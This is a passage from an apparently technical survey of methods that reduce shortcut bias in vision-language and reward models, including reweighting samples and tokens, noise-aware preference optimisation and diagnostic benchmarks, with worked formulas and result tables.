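A different way to find shortcut-prone pairs is to change the suspected cue and see whether the score changes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, do this for text-only reward models. Before training, they use simple rules to rewrite the chosen response in each pair, changing features such as formatting, verbosity and tone while keeping its main content. During training, they measure how much each rewrite changes the margin over the rejected response. The sensitivity of a pair is

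s = average change in the margin + μ × share of rewrites that reverse the preference

and its weight is

w = max(0.1, 1 − γs)

The constants μ and γ set the strength of the two effects, and Liu, Miao and colleagues use γ = 1. Suppose the chosen response has a margin of 2.0, and two rewrites lower it to 1.7 and 1.5. The average change is 0.4 and no preference reverses, so the weight is 0.6. If the rewrites lower the margin to 0.8 and −0.2, the average change is 1.7 and the weight drops to its minimum of 0.1.

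The SFC infers a shortcut from a second model's success, whereas DynaCF measures how much the reward model itself depends on superficial features. Under DynaCF, a pair that is easy to judge from its text keeps its full weight if the judgement does not depend on style. DynaCF therefore avoids much of the problem with useful text cues, but it works only for cues that the rules can change without changing the meaning. The sensitivity also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score would double the average change and lower the weight, even though the ranking of responses would stay the same.

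The main test was RM-Bench, in which the worse response in each hard pair has the more attractive style. Reweighting raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on these pairs from 41.3% to 50.0% and its overall accuracy from 69.0% to 73.1%. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% on hard pairs and from 72.2% to 74.2% overall. Qwen3-4B had scored below chance on hard pairs, so reweighting removed its systematic preference for style but only brought its accuracy up to chance.

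Liu, Miao and colleagues got the full gain only when they updated the weights frequently. Computing them once before training lowered Qwen3-4B's overall score to 66.4%, below ordinary training, and computing them once after a short initial phase gave 67.7%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned its shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will later cause problems. Li and colleagues' weights also change during training, which may be one reason they work, but the team did not compare them with fixed weights.

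Liu, Miao and colleagues have not tested DynaCF on multimodal reward models. A multimodal version could also edit the image and check that the score changes, since a good reward model's score should depend on whether the object in question is present but not on formatting.

### Evidence from newer models

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published independent replications of the two-branch method and no published tests of it on models newer than InternVL2. The gains at three model sizes come from one research group and one model family, so it is unclear how much the method would help reward models built on current systems.

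The problem persists in newer models. InternVL3-9B, a later model from the same family, still kept about half of its accuracy on a set of ordinary free-form questions when *Same Reward, Different Skills* tested it without the images. Reward models built on newer systems also learn text shortcuts. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small scoring layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL. In one test, the layer learned to prefer human-written captions to model-written captions of the same images. It then scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where chance is 50%. The two kinds of caption differ in length and style as well as accuracy, and the layer had learned differences other than accuracy.

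Their remedy is to change the pairs instead of the weights. They take a real caption, such as one about two brown horses beside a red fence, and change one fact, such as making the fence blue. The original is the chosen response and the edited version is the rejected one. Both have the same author and style, and in two thirds of the pairs they also have the same length. POVID also makes rejected responses by adding errors, but it doesn't control the rest of the text in this way.

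Even these pairs did not remove every text cue. On a length-sensitive part of the benchmark, the scoring layer for the 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8% and the one for the 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. Both had learned from the same kind of edited captions but acquired opposite preferences about length. A text-only model might also guess that a blue fence is less likely than a red one. Li, Fan and colleagues did not combine their pairs with reweighting.

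Their results also show why accuracy on preference pairs is not enough to judge a reward model. Two scoring layers trained on different halves of the edited captions had almost the same accuracy on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3%, but scored 72.0% and 78.4% on VL-RewardBench's test of invented details. Another layer, trained on the captioning model's own correct and incorrect outputs, scored lower on VL-RewardBench than the layers trained on edited captions. Yet when used to pick the best of 16 captions, it reduced the share of captions that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, while the others brought no improvement. The best-of-64 results for the two-branch method therefore usefully supplement its accuracy on other datasets, although they too come from a single model's responses.

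## Weighting samples and tokens when training vision-language models

A reward model gives each response a single score, so one weight per training pair is enough. A vision-language model that writes long answers needs finer weights. In the answer "The cat on the floor is white", the word "white" may depend on the image, while "the" follows from grammar. The loss on an answer is the average of the losses on its tokens, so one weight for the whole answer scales the loss on both words equally. Since 2024, several methods have weighted each token by how much it depends on the image.

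### Visual Information Gain

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measure this dependence with Visual Information Gain (VIG):

VIG = L(A | Q) − L(A | Q, I)

Here A is the training answer, Q the question and I the image. L(A | Q) and L(A | Q, I) are the model's average losses per token without and with the image. A positive VIG means the image makes the answer easier to predict. The Shortcut-Failure Coefficient is a ratio of similar losses, but it changes throughout training, whereas Lee and Hwang compute VIG once, before the main training begins.

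Developers usually train these models in two stages. The first stage trains only the projector on images and captions, and the second, called instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer questions. Lee and Hwang compute VIG with the model from the end of the first stage, by which point it can already connect images with words. To imitate a missing image, they blur the real one until its content is unrecognisable.

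In one test, the question and its answer stayed fixed and only the picture changed. The answer was "A white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl." VIG was 0.923 for the matching picture, 0.409 for a cat that was not white and −0.520 for a dog. A typical token of the answer was about 2.5 times as probable with the matching picture as with the blurred one, but only about 0.6 times as probable with the dog.

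The loss is an average over tokens, so VIG is too. The gain of the token in position t is

VIG_t = log p(a_t | earlier tokens, Q, I) − log p(a_t | earlier tokens, Q)

In the training data for LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, "white" had a gain of 3.59, "standing" 5.10 and "black" 6.08. A gain of 3.59 means that the image made the word about 36 times as probable. "The" had a gain of 0.03 and "of" 0.01. The model also receives the earlier tokens of the answer as input, so a token has a low gain if they already make it easy to predict. The fragment "ize", which completes a longer word, had a gain of 0.00.

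### Selection as weights of 0 and 1

Lee and Hwang use these scores to choose what to train on:

1. Rank all samples that have images by VIG. A sample is one training example, with its image, question and answer.
2. Keep the top p per cent, and let τ be the lowest VIG among them.
3. In each of these samples, compute the loss only on tokens whose own gain is at least τ. The other tokens stay in the input, so the model still reads the whole answer.

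This is reweighting with only two possible weights. The weight of token t in sample i is

w_{i,t} = 1 if VIG_i ≥ τ and VIG_{i,t} ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise

The table applies the rule to an invented answer, "The cat is white", with two values of τ.

| Token | Loss with blurred image | Loss with image | Gain | Weight if τ = 0.046 | Weight if τ = −0.021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
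| cat | 3.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1 | 1 |
| is | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| white | 4.00 | 0.41 | 3.59 | 1 | 1 |

The sample's VIG is 1.41, so it passes both thresholds. Training uses only the two words that depend on the image when τ is 0.046, and all four words when τ is −0.021.

Both thresholds come from the experiments. Lee and Hwang set p to 70 for every model, which gave a τ of 0.046 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and −0.021 for the 7-billion-parameter version. Because τ is negative for the smaller model, words such as "the" stay in its loss, and training drops only the tokens in the selected samples that the image made less probable. This differs from the paper's description of the method as training only on visually informative words.

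### Results with fewer training tokens

Lee and Hwang tested the method on four models and left any text-only training samples unchanged. In the table, each pair of figures compares training on all the data with training on the selected data. MMBench is a set of multiple-choice questions covering 20 skills. The last column gives CHAIR, the share of image descriptions that mention at least one absent object, so lower is better.

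| Model | Share of answer tokens used | MM-Vet | MMBench | CV-Bench | Descriptions with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 66% | 28.6 → 32.7 | 65.5 → 66.3 | 59.2 → 62.5 | 52.9% → 47.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 21% | 36.2 → 36.9 | 67.5 → 68.7 | 60.2 → 62.9 | 52.0% → 48.2% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 65% | 33.2 → 35.5 | 65.9 → 67.8 | 60.2 → 63.9 | 28.1% → 25.7% |
| Open-Qwen2VL 2B | 59% | 37.8 → 39.0 | 78.6 → 79.7 | 69.0 → 70.0 | 29.8% → 27.7% |

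All eleven measures in the paper improved for all four models, though some by as little as 0.03 points. The method reduces training data more than computation, because scoring the samples took about six hours on eight graphics cards, while training took seven hours on eight more powerful ones.

The most direct test of shortcut bias paired VQA v2 images with misleading descriptions. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 32.1% of the questions about them correctly after ordinary training and 42.3% after selective training. Visual contrastive decoding, which changes how a trained model picks its words by comparing its predictions for a clear and a distorted image, reached only 33.5%. Without the misleading descriptions, LLaVA's accuracy was about 78% after either kind of training.

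Some other methods reduced invented objects more than selective training did. LACING, which changes the model's architecture, lowered the same model's CHAIR figure to 30.9%, compared with 47.0% for selective training. Combining the two lowered it to 28.1%.

Lee and Hwang also varied the selection for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The last column below gives the share of answers with invented content on MMHal-Bench.

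| Training data | MM-Vet | MMBench | Descriptions with absent objects | Answers with invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All samples | 28.6 | 65.5 | 52.9% | 71.3% |
| Random 70% of samples | 27.3 | 56.0 | 53.1% | 71.3% |
| Top 70% of samples, all tokens | 32.3 | 57.6 | 52.1% | 63.5% |
| Top 70%, selected tokens | 32.7 | 66.3 | 47.0% | 62.8% |
| Top 50%, selected tokens | 31.2 | 56.4 | 47.6% | 62.9% |
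| Top 30%, selected tokens | 34.0 | 56.9 | 48.7% | 63.0% |

Choosing samples accounts for most of the improvement on MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, and choosing tokens accounts for most of the drop in mentions of objects that aren't in the image. Figures for the same settings differ by up to 4.6 points between two of the paper's tables, so small differences mean little.

The MMBench results are harder to explain. Four of the six settings scored between 56 and 58, and the other two scored about 66. Lee and Hwang suggest that multiple-choice questions need broad training data, but that does not explain why ignoring some tokens in the same samples raised the score by almost 9 points. Perhaps the models differed in how well they had learned the answer format. They also state that choosing samples alone beat training on all the data on four benchmarks, but in their results it scored lower on two of them,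 MMBench and LLaVA-Bench.

### Graded weights and text-only reference models

The earlier *Seeing the Image* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) weights tokens without dropping any. Each token's weight is its logit with the image minus its logit without the image, limited to between 1 and 5 so that no token can count more than five times as much as another, then averaged over three neighbouring tokens.

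With LLaVA-NeXT 13B, this raised accuracy on chart questions from 63.8% to 67.2% and the score on document questions from 78.4 to 80.1. Lowering the minimum weight to 0 gave 66.3% on charts and 80.4 on documents. Giving tokens with no visual content a small weight rather than none made little difference in this experiment.

The weights can also come from a model that never receives images, like the question-only models in VQA. *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on captions alone and gives more weight to the tokens it predicts poorly. These often include words such as "red", but they would also include a photographer's name, which the image usually can't reveal. Weighting by the difference between the losses or logits with and without the image avoids this problem, because the name is hard to predict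 even with the image.

### Unusual answers and wrong labels

A token's gain cannot exceed its loss without the image, so common answers can gain little. If the scoring model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9 from the question alone, as in the earlier banana example, the image can add at most 0.11. For a green banana, the answer "green" can gain up to 2.30. When Lee and Hwang kept only the top 30% of samples, τ was 0.124. That cutoff would remove every yellow banana and keep the green ones, and the model could then learn that bananas are green. At the usual setting of 70%, both colours would stay.

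Wrong labels are less of a problem than with group weights, which amplify them. If someone labels a yellow banana "green" and the image lowers the probability of "green" from 0.1 to 0.01, the gain is −2.3, so selection removes the mistake. A text-only reference model would give the mislabelled banana the same high weight as a real green one.

Xiao and colleagues tested this protection by swapping the texts of 10% to 30% of their training images. Performance fell sharply under ordinary training but less with their weights. Such protection is useful because the data contain many errors. When people checked 100 samples from each of two widely used datasets written with the help of GPT models, about half contained something that contradicted the image.

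The protection fails if the scoring model makes the same mistake as the label. A picture of a laid table raises the model's probability for the word "fork" even if the table has no fork. If the caption mentions a fork, the false word has a positive gain and stays in the training data.

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens*, provide some evidence that this matters. They compare each token's probability given a clear image and a very noisy one, then give more weight to tokens that are more probable with the noisy image. This is roughly the opposite of selecting for high VIG, although the weighting is mild, since at the usual setting no token counts more than about 1.65 times as much as another in the same answer.

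The share of descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell in all five combinations of model and training data, by 3.0 to 8.2 points. When Shen and colleagues instead gave more weight to tokens that depend on the image, the share fell in three combinations and rose in two, but in all five the descriptions mentioned more of the objects that were present. The results may therefore differ partly because the first weighting makes a model more cautious about mentioning objects, while the second makes its descriptions more detailed. Lee and Hwang do not report how many real objects their models mentioned, so greater caution might also explain some of their improvement.

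Shen and colleagues also removed whole samples from the training data of LLaVA-1.5 7B.

| Samples removed | Descriptions with absent objects | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 78.7% |
| Random 10% | 52.8% | 78.6% |
| 10% least dependent on the image | 49.2% | 78.3% |
| 10% most dependent on the image | 44.4% | 76.9% |
| 20% least dependent on the image | 46.8% | 78.4% |
| 20% most dependent on the image | 48.4% | 75.2% |

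Removing the 10% of samples most dependent on the image led to the fewest mentions of objects absent from the image, consistent with the idea that the most detailed captions also contain the most false details. But at 20%, removing the least dependent samples worked better on both measures. Every figure comes from a single training run, and removing samples at random changed the result by 4 points or more. The experiment shows that high visual dependence does not guarantee good data, but it does not establish which samples are best to remove.

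### When a low gain is misleading

The score depends on the model that computes it. Lee and Hwang scored the same data with the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and kept the same share of samples each time. The samples chosen with the smaller model contained 87% of all answer tokens, while those chosen with the larger model contained only 49%. The answers chosen with the larger model were therefore much shorter on average, so the two selections must have differed considerably.

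A low gain may also mean that the scoring model can't yet use the image. At the end of the first stage, the model has learned to caption pictures but not to answer questions about them. Selection kept 98.4% of the samples from OCR-VQA, which asks about words shown in images, but only 44.2% of those from GQA, which asks about scenes and the relations between objects. Lee and Hwang take this as a sign that GQA's questions depend more on text.

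But in their analysis of benchmarks, most gains on GQA were negative, whereas an unnecessary image would give a gain close to zero. A negative gain means that the correct answer was less probable with the clear image than with the blurred one, possibly because the model misunderstood the picture. The model may still have a lot to learn from such a sample.

Samples that depend mostly on text can also teach facts and reasoning. Lee and Hwang found little sign of a loss on text-only tests. LLaVA-1.5 7B's score fell from 51.7% to 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 15.3% to 15.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training data still included about 40,000 text-only samples, which probably helped. The figures reported for the 13-billion-parameter model are identical, apparently by mistake, so they provide no further evidence. The experiments also did not include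 a university-level benchmark like MMMU.

### Token weights in reinforcement learning

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning. GRPO applies an answer's advantage, its reward relative to the group average, equally to every token in the answer. If a model reads a number from a chart and then calculates correctly, GRPO reinforces the number, the calculation and words like "the" to the same degree.

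*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) changes each token's advantage according to how much the token depends on the image. The method compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with and without the image, because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers and there is no fixed training answer whose loss could serve as a reference. The difference, S, is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. The method takes log(1 + S) to keep a few extreme tokens from dominating and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It then strengthens the advantage of tokens above a threshold and weakens that of the others. A final adjustment keeps the total advantage of the answer unchanged.

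Dropping the other tokens altogether can hurt performance. *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026) reports that training only on the tokens most sensitive to the image gave worse results than ordinary GRPO. The model read images well but did not learn to reason coherently about them. The paper's solution is to weight both these tokens and those where the model is uncertain how to continue, which often mark decisions in its reasoning. Lee and Hwang's models improved despite training only on selected tokens, perhaps because most of the training answers were descriptions or short replies, with few long chains of reasoning.

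*PEAR* (October 2026) also combines visual dependence with uncertainty. Its weights start from visual dependence and rise at uncertain tokens, so a reasoning step that doesn't refer to the image can still receive credit. It rescales both measures within each response so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest about 1. This makes tokens comparable within a response but removes differences between responses. Even if a response hardly uses the image, its most dependent token gets a visual score of about 1.

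### Noise-aware preference optimisation

Preference training can also weaken shortcuts by teaching the model to reject biased answers. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) create such answers by hiding either the image or the question. A model that sees only the question "Is the color of the bear white?" may answer that the bear is brown, because most bears are. If the image shows a polar bear, this language-biased answer becomes the rejected response, and a better answer from an existing dataset becomes the chosen one. Hiding the question instead produces vision-biased answers, which tend to contain irrelevant details of the image.

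The usual loss for such pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, it computes a margin

ψ = β log( π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l) )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under a fixed copy from before training, and β a constant. The loss is −log σ(ψ), where σ(ψ) is the Bradley–Terry probability for this margin.

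If the bear in the picture is brown, however, the supposedly biased answer is right, and training against it does harm. Noise-aware preference optimisation (NaPO) limits this harm with a different loss:

L = (1 − σ(ψ)^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this becomes the DPO loss. With q fixed, each pair's gradient is the DPO gradient multiplied by σ(ψ)^q, so the loss implicitly weights the pairs. The table gives the size of the gradient with respect to the margin.

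| σ(ψ) | DPO | NaPO, q = 0.5 | NaPO, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the model has moved towards the rejected response. NaPO gives these pairs much less weight, which makes sense if the rejected response was actually good. But a strong shortcut can also produce a low σ(ψ), and NaPO then reduces the influence of a pair that could correct the shortcut.

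Zhang and colleagues adjust q during training with the formula q = 1 − σ(αψ), where α is a constant and ψ is the average margin over a batch. Margins are zero at the start, so q begins at 0.5. As the margins grow, q falls and the loss becomes more like DPO. They chose this rule after labelling 100 examples by hand and finding that the margins of wrongly constructed pairs were usually smaller.

They also weight the three types of pair, in which the rejected response is the original, language-biased or vision-biased one. Each type's weight is its share of the total margin, so the pairs that the model already separates best count most. If the three margins are 1, 2 and 1, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

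The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The first two scores come from VLind-Bench, which tests for reliance on common sense and on language patterns. Higher is better for both scores.

| Training | Common-sense score | Language score | Responses with absent objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.6% |
| DPO, original pairs | 39.4 | 25.4 | 32.0% |
| DPO, with biased pairs added | 43.4 | 32.2 | 29.0% |
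| NaPO, without weights for the types | 50.0 | 38.2 | 27.7% |
| Full method | 58.9 | 44.0 | 25.7% |

The new loss and the weights improved the VLind-Bench scores more than the biased pairs alone did. The full method beat DPO on the original pairs by 19.5 and 18.6 points on the two scores with the smaller model, but by only 5.0 and 3.9 points with the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model trained for one pass through the data instead of four, so its size may not be the only reason for the smaller gains.

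### Harder negatives instead of weights

*Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MBPO, which puts more effort into constructing the rejected responses. MBPO first picks its chosen responses, 10,000 training answers that depend strongly on the image, using a score much like VIG but with a blank image instead of a blurred one.

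MBPO creates the rejected responses by slightly changing the pixels of each image in 20 steps. Each step follows the gradient to make the chosen response less probable. The model then answers the original question using the altered image. In one example about historical landmarks, Qwen2-VL named the Colosseum and the Pantheon when given such an image. With random noise instead, it said only that there was a castle. The model can learn more from a specific, plausible mistake than from a vague answer.

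Every chosen response gets a reward of 2 and every rejected one a reward of 0, so the visual score affects only which samples enter the training set. MBPO also trains on about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions, for which the model generates new answers that a program can check. The next table breaks MBPO down by part for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | Responses with absent objects | MM-Vet |
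|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 62.2 |
| Pairs made with random noise | 12.4% | 61.5 |
| Pairs made with altered pixels | 7.5% | 61.3 |
| Checkable questions only | 9.1% | 63.0 |
| Full method | 6.4% | 64.4 |

The harder negatives reduced invented objects much more than random noise did, but they did not improve MM-Vet by themselves. The checkable questions improved both measures without any special negatives. The full method changed almost nothing on some benchmarks, such as MMBench, where the score went from 83.2 to 83.1.

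### EgoArgus and attention reweighting

*EgoArgus* (Tang, Liu and Yen, 2026) tested two existing remedies on a harder kind of conflict. Its benchmark pairs first-person videos with dialogue that may help, distract or mislead. In one case, the user claims to have turned off a tap, but the video shows it running. On four-option questions where the dialogue contradicted the video, seven models averaged 18.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They averaged 63.0% on questions that required both the dialogue and the video.

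Tang and colleagues tried one remedy, NaPO, by training Qwen3.5-2B on pairs of responses about still images. Overall accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.9%, and accuracy on the contradictory questions fell from 18.4% to 15.7%. Accuracy improved only on questions whose answers were in the dialogue, from 73.7% to 75.4%. The test used one small model, and the training pairs contained no misleading dialogue, so the result mainly shows that the benefit Zhang and colleagues found does not necessarily carry over to other settings.

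The other remedy changes attention weights while the trained model generates its answer. It adds a number ε to the attention score of every visual token, which multiplies that token's weight by e^ε before the weights are rescaled. An ε of 5 multiplies the weight by about 148, and an ε of −5 divides it by the same amount. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3.5-2B.

| ε | Dialogue and video both needed | Dialogue contradicts video | Answer only in video, unrelated dialogue | Answer only in dialogue |
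|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 67.5% | 15.9% | 44.4% | 74.1% |
| −5 | 67.3% | 15.9% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 16.5% | 44.2% | 72.6% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 18.5% | 26.6% | 38.7% |

Increasing attention to the video barely helped when the dialogue was misleading, and the strongest setting ruined performance on everything else. However, reducing attention to the video also had almost no effect, even on questions that could be answered only from the video. The model had probably passed visual information to other tokens before the change took effect. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that stronger or earlier changes to attention would not help.

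The model could answer many of these questions from the video. When Tang and colleagues removed the contradictory dialogue from a subset of the questions, accuracy rose from 16.0% to 57.0%. But always relying on the video would fail whenever the answer is in the dialogue, so the model has to select the right source for each question.

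## Shortcuts that a single-modality model cannot detect

Weighting training examples with a text-only model works only if the shortcut is in the text and the training data contain examples where it fails. The racket rule does not meet the first condition, because it combines words in the question with an object in the image. Recordings of musical instruments often do not meet the second, because the instrument in the picture is nearly always the one making the sound.

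### Rules that combine words and objects

To find such rules, Dancette and colleagues reduced each example in the VQA v2 training set to a list of the words in its question, the objects a detector found in its image, and its answer, ignoring word order and object positions. An algorithm searched about 413,000 of these lists for combinations that occurred about eight or more times. Each combination that included an answer became a rule. For example, one rule gives the answer "tennis" when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket.

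A rule's confidence is the share of matching examples that it answers correctly. Dancette and colleagues discarded rules with a confidence below 30%. If the same words and objects led to several answers, they kept the rule with the highest confidence. They also removed longer rules that did worse than a shorter rule with the same answer.

About 1.12 million rules remained. About 50,000 used only words, 77,000 used only objects, and about a million (90%) used both. Many also worked on new data. The racket rule, for example, gave the correct answer for 99% of the 291 matching examples in the validation set.

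The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) goes too far in concluding from the 90% that 90% of the dataset's bias is multimodal, because the rules overlap heavily. For example, one rule combines "what", "animals" and a giraffe, and another only adds the word "these". The question alone also predicts about as many answers as this large collection of mostly multimodal rules. A neural network given only the questions got 44.1% of the validation set right, while a classifier built from the rules got 42.3%.

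Trained models seem to use some of these rules. One rule predicts the answer "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the image contains a skateboard. It matched 31 validation examples and was wrong on four of them. UpDn and ViLBERT, a model pretrained on images and captions, answered "skateboarding" on all 31, including those four. The question-only model never gave that answer and mostly answered "baseball". A bias-only model without the image would therefore not detect this shortcut.

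### What text-only weights do to the racket rule

In the training set, 667 examples match the racket rule, and the answer to 654 of them is "tennis". Suppose a question-only model gives "tennis" a probability of 0.3 and gives the correct answer to each of the 13 exceptions a probability of 0.1. Direct weighting by 1 − b then gives each tennis example a weight of 0.7 and each exception a weight of 0.9. The tennis examples still make up 97.5% of the total weight, compared with 98.1% before, so the rule remains almost as useful for reducing the loss.

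Giving more weight to examples where the image contributes in any way can worsen shortcut bias. Suppose the main model has learned the racket rule and is given an exception whose correct answer is "soccer". The table shows two measures from earlier sections, the Shortcut-Failure Coefficient (SFC) and Visual Information Gain (VIG), calculated from invented losses.

| Correct answer | Loss from the question alone | Loss with the image | SFC | VIG |
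|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 1.15 |
| Soccer | 2.30 | 3.91 | 0.37 | −1.61 |

Both measures favour the example that the racket rule gets right and give less weight to the exception, or drop it. They show that the image helped, but not whether the model read the scene or only detected a racket. In practice, VIG comes from a model that has not yet been trained to answer questions, so the effect could be weaker than in this example.

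### Scores on VQA-CE

Dancette and colleagues used their rules to build the VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE) test. It divides the VQA v2 validation set into 63,298 counterexamples, on which every matching rule gives the wrong answer, and 147,681 easy examples, on which at least one rule is right. It leaves out the 3,375 examples that match no rule. Unlike VQA-CP, it needs no special training set, so researchers can test any model trained on VQA v2.

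The table shows results from 2021 and 2022, now mainly of historical interest. All the methods except ViLBERT use UpDn as the main model. LfF ("Learning from Failure") reweights examples using a deliberately biased model that receives both inputs. CSS adds training examples with important words or objects masked. The random images method is from Teney and colleagues. *Generative Bias for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) presents GenB, whose bias model receives the question with random noise in place of the image and learns to imitate the main model's answers.

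| Method | All of VQA v2 validation | Counterexamples | Easy examples | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn, ordinary training | 63.5% | 33.9% | 76.7% | 39.7% |
| RUBi | 61.9% | 32.3% | 75.0% | 44.2% |
| Learned-mixin+H | 61.2% | 34.3% | 73.1% | 52.1% |
| Learned-mixin+H with CSS | 53.6% | 34.4% | 62.1% | 59.0% |
| LfF | 63.6% | 34.3% | 76.6% | 39.5% |
| Random images | 63.3% | 34.4% | 76.2% | 55.4% |
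| GenB | 57.9% | 34.8% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
| ViLBERT | 67.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% | – |

The methods that gained 12 to 19 points on VQA-CP gained less than one point on the counterexamples, and RUBi lost 1.7. The ESR regulariser and a variant of learned-mixin+H also did slightly worse than ordinary training. GenB gained the most, 0.9 points, but its overall accuracy fell by 5.7. ViLBERT did better than all of them without any correction for bias, though it also has a different architecture.

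The gap of about 30 points between UpDn's overall score and its score on the counterexamples reflects more than reliance on shortcuts. Most yes/no questions are in the easy set, and the counterexamples more often need an answer from a larger vocabulary, so even a model without shortcuts would probably do worse on them. Some counterexamples also come from errors by the object detector, which in one case mistook a scooter for a skateboard, although using human labels for the objects led to similar conclusions. Comparing methods on the same counterexamples is therefore more informative than comparing the two sets of questions.

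*Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* also tested this, using nine test sets that each contain answers that are rare for one kind of cue. On the three sets whose cue combines the question with an object, learned-mixin+H lowered UpDn's accuracy by 0.3, 3.2 and 2.0 points. Versions with a question-only or image-only bias model changed it by −1.1 to +0.5 points. The pretrained LXMERT scored 7 to 11 points higher than UpDn, but it also scored 7 points higher on the ordinary test, so it may have been a better model overall.

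Few results on VQA-CE seem to have appeared since, so the scores above are weak evidence of how much current vision-language models rely on rules like the racket rule.

### Bias-only models with access to both inputs

One approach is to give the bias-only model both inputs but make it too simple to solve the task properly. It might learn that "sport" in the question and a racket in the image mean tennis, but fail to account for the question being about the field in the background.

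In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) first trained a smaller model on the full input, froze it and used it as the bias-only model for a larger one. The larger model always did poorly, and sometimes scored close to random guessing. The smaller models had at most half as many parameters but were still strong, and had probably learned much more than the shortcut, so training also discouraged the larger model from using valid methods.

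Their solution was to train the two models together, so that they divide the work. The combined prediction is

P(a | both) ∝ P(a | large) × P(a | small) / P(a)

This is a product of experts, adjusted for P(a), the frequency of answer a in the training data. If both models use the same cue, the formula counts it twice. Suppose two answers are equally common and a cue makes one of them 90% likely. If both models use the cue, the combined prediction is 98.8%, and the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.45. Training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one of the models. A small additional loss on the small model's own predictions makes that model more likely to keep the simple cues, and testing uses the large model.

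This method raised accuracy by 10 points on a VQA dataset. However, that dataset tests for shortcuts based on the type of question, so the gain does not show that the method removes multimodal shortcuts. The method also depends on the difference in size between the two models. When Clark and colleagues used two copies of the same model, the results were often worse than with ordinary training.

A simple pattern is also not always a shortcut. For example, the answer to a "how many" question is a number whatever the image shows, and the small model may learn this instead of the large one. Clark and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the small model during testing, but only to rule out answers to which it gives a very low probability.

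Cho and colleagues compared several bias models on VQA-CP, using the same loss for each. The main model scored 56.7% with a question-only bias model and 52.5% with a full UpDn bias model that received both the image and the question. On "other" questions, the scores were 49.4% and 40.4%, compared with 45.1% after ordinary training. This fits Clark and colleagues' explanation that a strong bias model with both inputs discourages the main model from using valid methods. But the comparison favours question-only bias models, because the main shortcut in VQA-CP is in the question.

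The mined rules could serve as a bias-only model, since they ignore word order and the positions of objects, but Dancette and colleagues used them only for testing. Balancing the racket rule alone would require a weight of about 50 on each of its 13 exceptions, which would make the effective sample size small, as group weights do.

### The Factorized Modality Diagnostic

A bias-only model with access to both inputs still needs examples where the shortcut fails. If the picture and the sound always agree, a model that answers questions about sound from the picture makes no mistakes in training, and no model can identify exceptions.

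Ma and Lin created the missing disagreements by swapping pictures and soundtracks between two clips that share a question but have different answers. For each of the four combinations of picture and soundtrack, their Factorized Modality Diagnostic measures the margin m, the log-probability of the first clip's answer minus that of the second's.

Suppose the question is "Is there a cello sound?" A cello is visible and audible in the first clip, and a trumpet is visible and audible in the second. The margins in this table are invented. A positive margin means that the model prefers "yes".

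| | Cello sound | Trumpet sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cello picture | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Trumpet picture | 0.4 | −1.6 |

The sound effect E_A is the average change in the margin when only the sound changes, and the image effect E_V is the average change when only the picture changes:

E_A = ½ [(2.0 − 0.2) + (0.4 − (−1.6))] = 1.9

E_V = ½ [(2.0 − 0.4) + (0.2 − (−1.6))] = 1.7

The Shortcut Index is the picture's share of the total:

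SI = |E_V| / (|E_A| + |E_V|)

The index in this example is 1.7 / 3.6, or 0.47. A model that uses only the sound to answer a question about sound has an index of 0. The model in the example is right on both original clips, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal that it wrongly answers "yes" when a cello is visible and a trumpet is playing.

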